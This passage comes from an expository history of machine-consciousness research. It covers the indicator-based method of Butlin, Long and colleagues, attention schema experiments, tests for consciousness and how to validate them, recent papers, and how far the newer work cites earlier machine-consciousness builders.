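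The method allows for such doubts by using degrees of confidence. To take invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that functionalism is true and, if it is, a 30% chance that workspace theory is right. They also think there is a 50% chance that a machine's workspace is similar enough to a human one. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance that the machine is conscious for the reasons workspace theory gives. In practice, the last figure would be the hardest to choose, because experiments on people do not show how far a process can differ from the human one and still produce experience.

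Butlin, Long and colleagues expect the list to change. In 1990 a similar list for brains might well have included Crick and Koch's rhythm of 40 to 70 cycles a second. Cleeremans and colleagues now say that evidence has excluded the popular hypothesis that consciousness is uniquely associated with a rhythm of 40 cycles a second.

### One indicator and a network that catches a ball

Attention schema theory provides the simplest example of an indicator. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposed that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention to control that attention, and that this model underlies people's belief that they have experiences. A machine has the matching indicator if it has a predictive model that represents the current state of its attention and helps control it.

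In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained a small network, with three layers of 200 artificial neurons, to catch a ball falling on an unpredictable path. The network received a noisy image and could move a "spotlight" that removed the noise from one part of the image, so a good strategy was to keep the spotlight on the ball. A second input, the attention schema, showed where the spotlight was. The network learned the task much better with this input than without it, although it had the spotlight in both cases.

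Butlin, Long and colleagues judged that the network had part of the indicator, because it controlled something like attention by using a representation of it. But the schema was not a predictive model. The experimenters supplied it, and it was always correct. The spotlight was also only a movable feature of the input, whereas attention governs how information flows inside a system. A later system by Liu and colleagues came closer by learning to predict the behaviour of its own attention layers, and it outperformed other arrangements of the same components.

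Wilterson and Graziano had shown with their ball-catching network that a model of attention can help a system control its attention. This is the kind of result Seth had wanted from weak artificial consciousness, and it is useful even if the network felt nothing. The example is less reassuring about using one theory's requirements as a test for experience, since a network of a few hundred units came fairly close to meeting them.

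### The verdicts of 2023

The group used the method to check large language models, including GPT-4, and a system called Perceiver against global workspace theory. They also examined three systems for agency and embodiment: one that acted in a virtual 3D world, one that controlled a virtual rodent's body, and PaLM-E, a language model connected to other kinds of input. None of these systems was a strong candidate for consciousness. But most or all of the indicators seemed achievable with existing methods, so the group thought conscious AI could realistically be built in the near term if functionalism was true.

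These verdicts were about particular systems and do not automatically apply to later ones. An AI system that pursues goals over a long task may meet the agency indicator more fully than a 2023 chatbot did, even if it uses similar language technology.

Butlin, Long and colleagues looked inside the systems because they distrusted behaviour as evidence of consciousness. Companies train language models on human writing, which is full of descriptions of experience, and have an incentive to make the models sound human. The philosopher Susan Schneider had proposed keeping a machine away from human writing about consciousness, then testing whether it grasps ideas about the subject. The group doubted that anyone could withhold enough to prevent imitation and still leave the machine able to discuss consciousness.

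Inspecting a network's internals is also difficult. Engineers may know its design, how they trained it and what it can do without knowing whether it has learned a model of how its outputs affect its inputs. To find out, they would need to examine the information in its hidden layers.

One member of the group, the philosopher Jonathan Birch, had argued against using theories in this way to assess animals. He reasoned that researchers would have to know which animals are conscious before they could know how closely an animal's brain must match the human pattern. The group replied that the method is more useful for machines because there is less other evidence to go on, whereas animals' kinship with humans and their complex behaviour already provide some. Koch had given kinship as a reason to study monkeys before robots, and the group now treated machines' lack of it as a reason to rely on theory.

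The same year, the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science published an open letter recommending support for research on consciousness and its application to AI. Butlin, Long and colleagues endorsed the recommendation. The letter shows that some consciousness researchers now wanted their field to include AI, but it contained no judgement of any machine or of the builders' work.

Researchers in the field disagreed about whether engineers should go further. By 2023 Metzinger, whose theory of the self Holland had drawn on for CRONOS, had called for a moratorium on work that could lead to conscious AI. Graziano argued in favour of conscious AI because he thought machines with attention schemas would be capable of empathy.

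### How could anyone check a test?

Cleeremans and colleagues think a test for consciousness would be a key development for the field. They would like to apply it to infants, fetuses and patients, as well as to animals, AI, organoids (brain-like tissue grown from cells) and xenobots (tiny robots made of living cells). They think progress on consciousness would affect medicine, law, animal welfare and technology. Machines pose a particular difficulty because, as far as Cleeremans and colleagues can tell, machines perform complicated functions without any experience.

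Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot has feelings may neglect human relationships for it or become easier to manipulate. But if a machine did have feelings and nobody recognized them, people might mistreat it.

*Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024) reports that most proposed tests for consciousness are of limited use, and that there are none for many of the groups that need them most. It classifies tests along several dimensions and identifies strategies for validating them.

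Researchers usually validate a medical test by trying it first on cases where the answer is known. In people, they checked the eye-movement method against button presses and the magnetic-pulse method against sleep and anaesthesia. Using a test on a new group assumes that this group resembles the old one in the relevant ways. That assumption is modest for a patient with a brain injury and larger for an octopus, and for a computer it is nearly the same as the claim in dispute.

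No machine is yet known to be conscious, so researchers cannot check their tests against one and have to look for indirect support. One approach is to see whether tests based on different ideas agree about the same creatures. Butlin, Long and colleagues thought that extending theories to animals would help by showing which features of the human process can vary. They also suggested building AI systems that can reliably examine their own states, so that the systems' reports might be informative. An engineer could check reports about memory or confidence against a system's internal records, but has no such record for checking reports about experience.

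### Work from 2025 and 2026

The indicator method reached one of the field's main journals when *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* accepted *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). Most of the original group took part, though Frith was no longer an author, and Bayne and Chalmers joined. The updated method also covers theories that do not yet exist, and its users explore what each would imply for a given AI system. It still produces degrees of confidence rather than a pass or fail.

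In 2026 eight of these researchers returned to the subject in the same journal. *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026) discusses mimicry, which had led the 2023 group to distrust behavioural tests. Other work that year also concerned the principles for judging machines, including Kanai and Ma's defence of functionalism and the new calculations applying IIT to computers. Neither reached a conclusion about a particular language model.

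Roboticists helped write *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (2025). Four of its nine authors worked at the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics in Paris, and the others included ethicists and a neuroscientist. Evers, Farisco and colleagues proposed studying separate components of consciousness instead of asking whether a machine is simply conscious or not. They began with awareness and suggested that, at a minimum, an aware system must use information intentionally to achieve goals.

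They also warned, much as Seth had in 2009, against measuring a property that a theory equates with consciousness and then claiming to have discovered consciousness. The warning applies to the indicators too, although Butlin, Long and colleagues partly avoid the problem by making their confidence that a machine is conscious depend on their confidence in the theory.

### Whom the papers cite

Citations are the clearest evidence of whether neuroscientists considered the builders' work when they took up the subject of machine consciousness. The seven builders to look for are Aleksander, Franklin, Haikonen, Holland, Chella, Sloman and Shanahan.

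None of the seven appears among the 94 references in the 2017 article by Dehaene and colleagues, or among the 23 references added by the two letters and the response. The closest is a paper on sex robots, cited by Spatola and Urbanska, whose first author, Matthias Scheutz, had asked at the Memphis meeting what it is like to be an artificial agent.

The omission is most noticeable in the passage on giving machines global availability. Dehaene and colleagues cited Baars's 1988 book and mentioned blackboard systems, then moved directly to PathNet without mentioning IDA. The omission may have been innocent. A review in *Science* has little space, and this one was about what neuroscience could offer the designers of neural networks, while IDA was not a neural network.

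*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* has a better record of acknowledging the builders. Butlin, Long and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Franklin and Arthur Graesser and a 2006 paper by Shanahan as proposals for building a global workspace. They also cite Shanahan and Baars on what the workspace is for, and thank Shanahan for contributing to their discussions. They cite Harnad's 2003 proposal to use the Turing test, probably from the paper he wrote for Holland's journal issue.

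But these mentions are brief. The section on how to build systems with each indicator describes two workspace designs: a 2021 plan by Rufin VanRullen and Kanai, and a set of experiments by Anirudh Goyal, Bengio and others. It mentions none of the seven builders and does not discuss IDA, although IDA had run and neither of the newer projects had produced a system that clearly met all four workspace indicators.

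### Old questions or new ones?

The field may have rediscovered questions the builders had already asked. IDA fits the workspace part of the checklist surprisingly well, with its parallel codelets, competition for a single broadcast and repeated cycles. On a generous interpretation, Franklin's program had all four workspace indicators about twenty years before anyone wrote them down. Either IDA was a better candidate than most people thought, or the indicators are easy to satisfy if read loosely. Butlin, Long and colleagues acknowledged the second possibility when they wrote that surprisingly simple systems might meet a liberal version of a theory.

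Other parts of the recent work also have precedents. Dehaene and colleagues imagined a car with an image of itself, which resembles the robot that Holland and Goodman had proposed at Banbury. Gamez had already worked out what each of three theories of consciousness implied about a single network. Goyal and Bengio share Aleksander's practical motive, since they want to borrow from conscious processing to make AI more capable.

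The other reading is that new systems raised new questions. Builders knew which mechanisms their machines contained because they had chosen them. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, and someone then has to find out which mechanisms have formed inside it. IDA wrote to sailors about jobs, whereas a language model can talk fluently about feelings because people have written so much about theirs. Holland's robot had one body, but a language model can run as many copies at once, so it is unclear what the conscious subject would be.

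The builders had raised many of the questions about mechanisms, more than brief citations of their work suggest. They had less reason to ask how to judge a machine that nobody had designed to be conscious. The newer systems also seem to have prompted neuroscientists' interest. Dehaene and colleagues opened their article with recent advances in neural networks, and the 2023 group wrote that systems able to imitate human conversation would lead many people to believe that AI was conscious.
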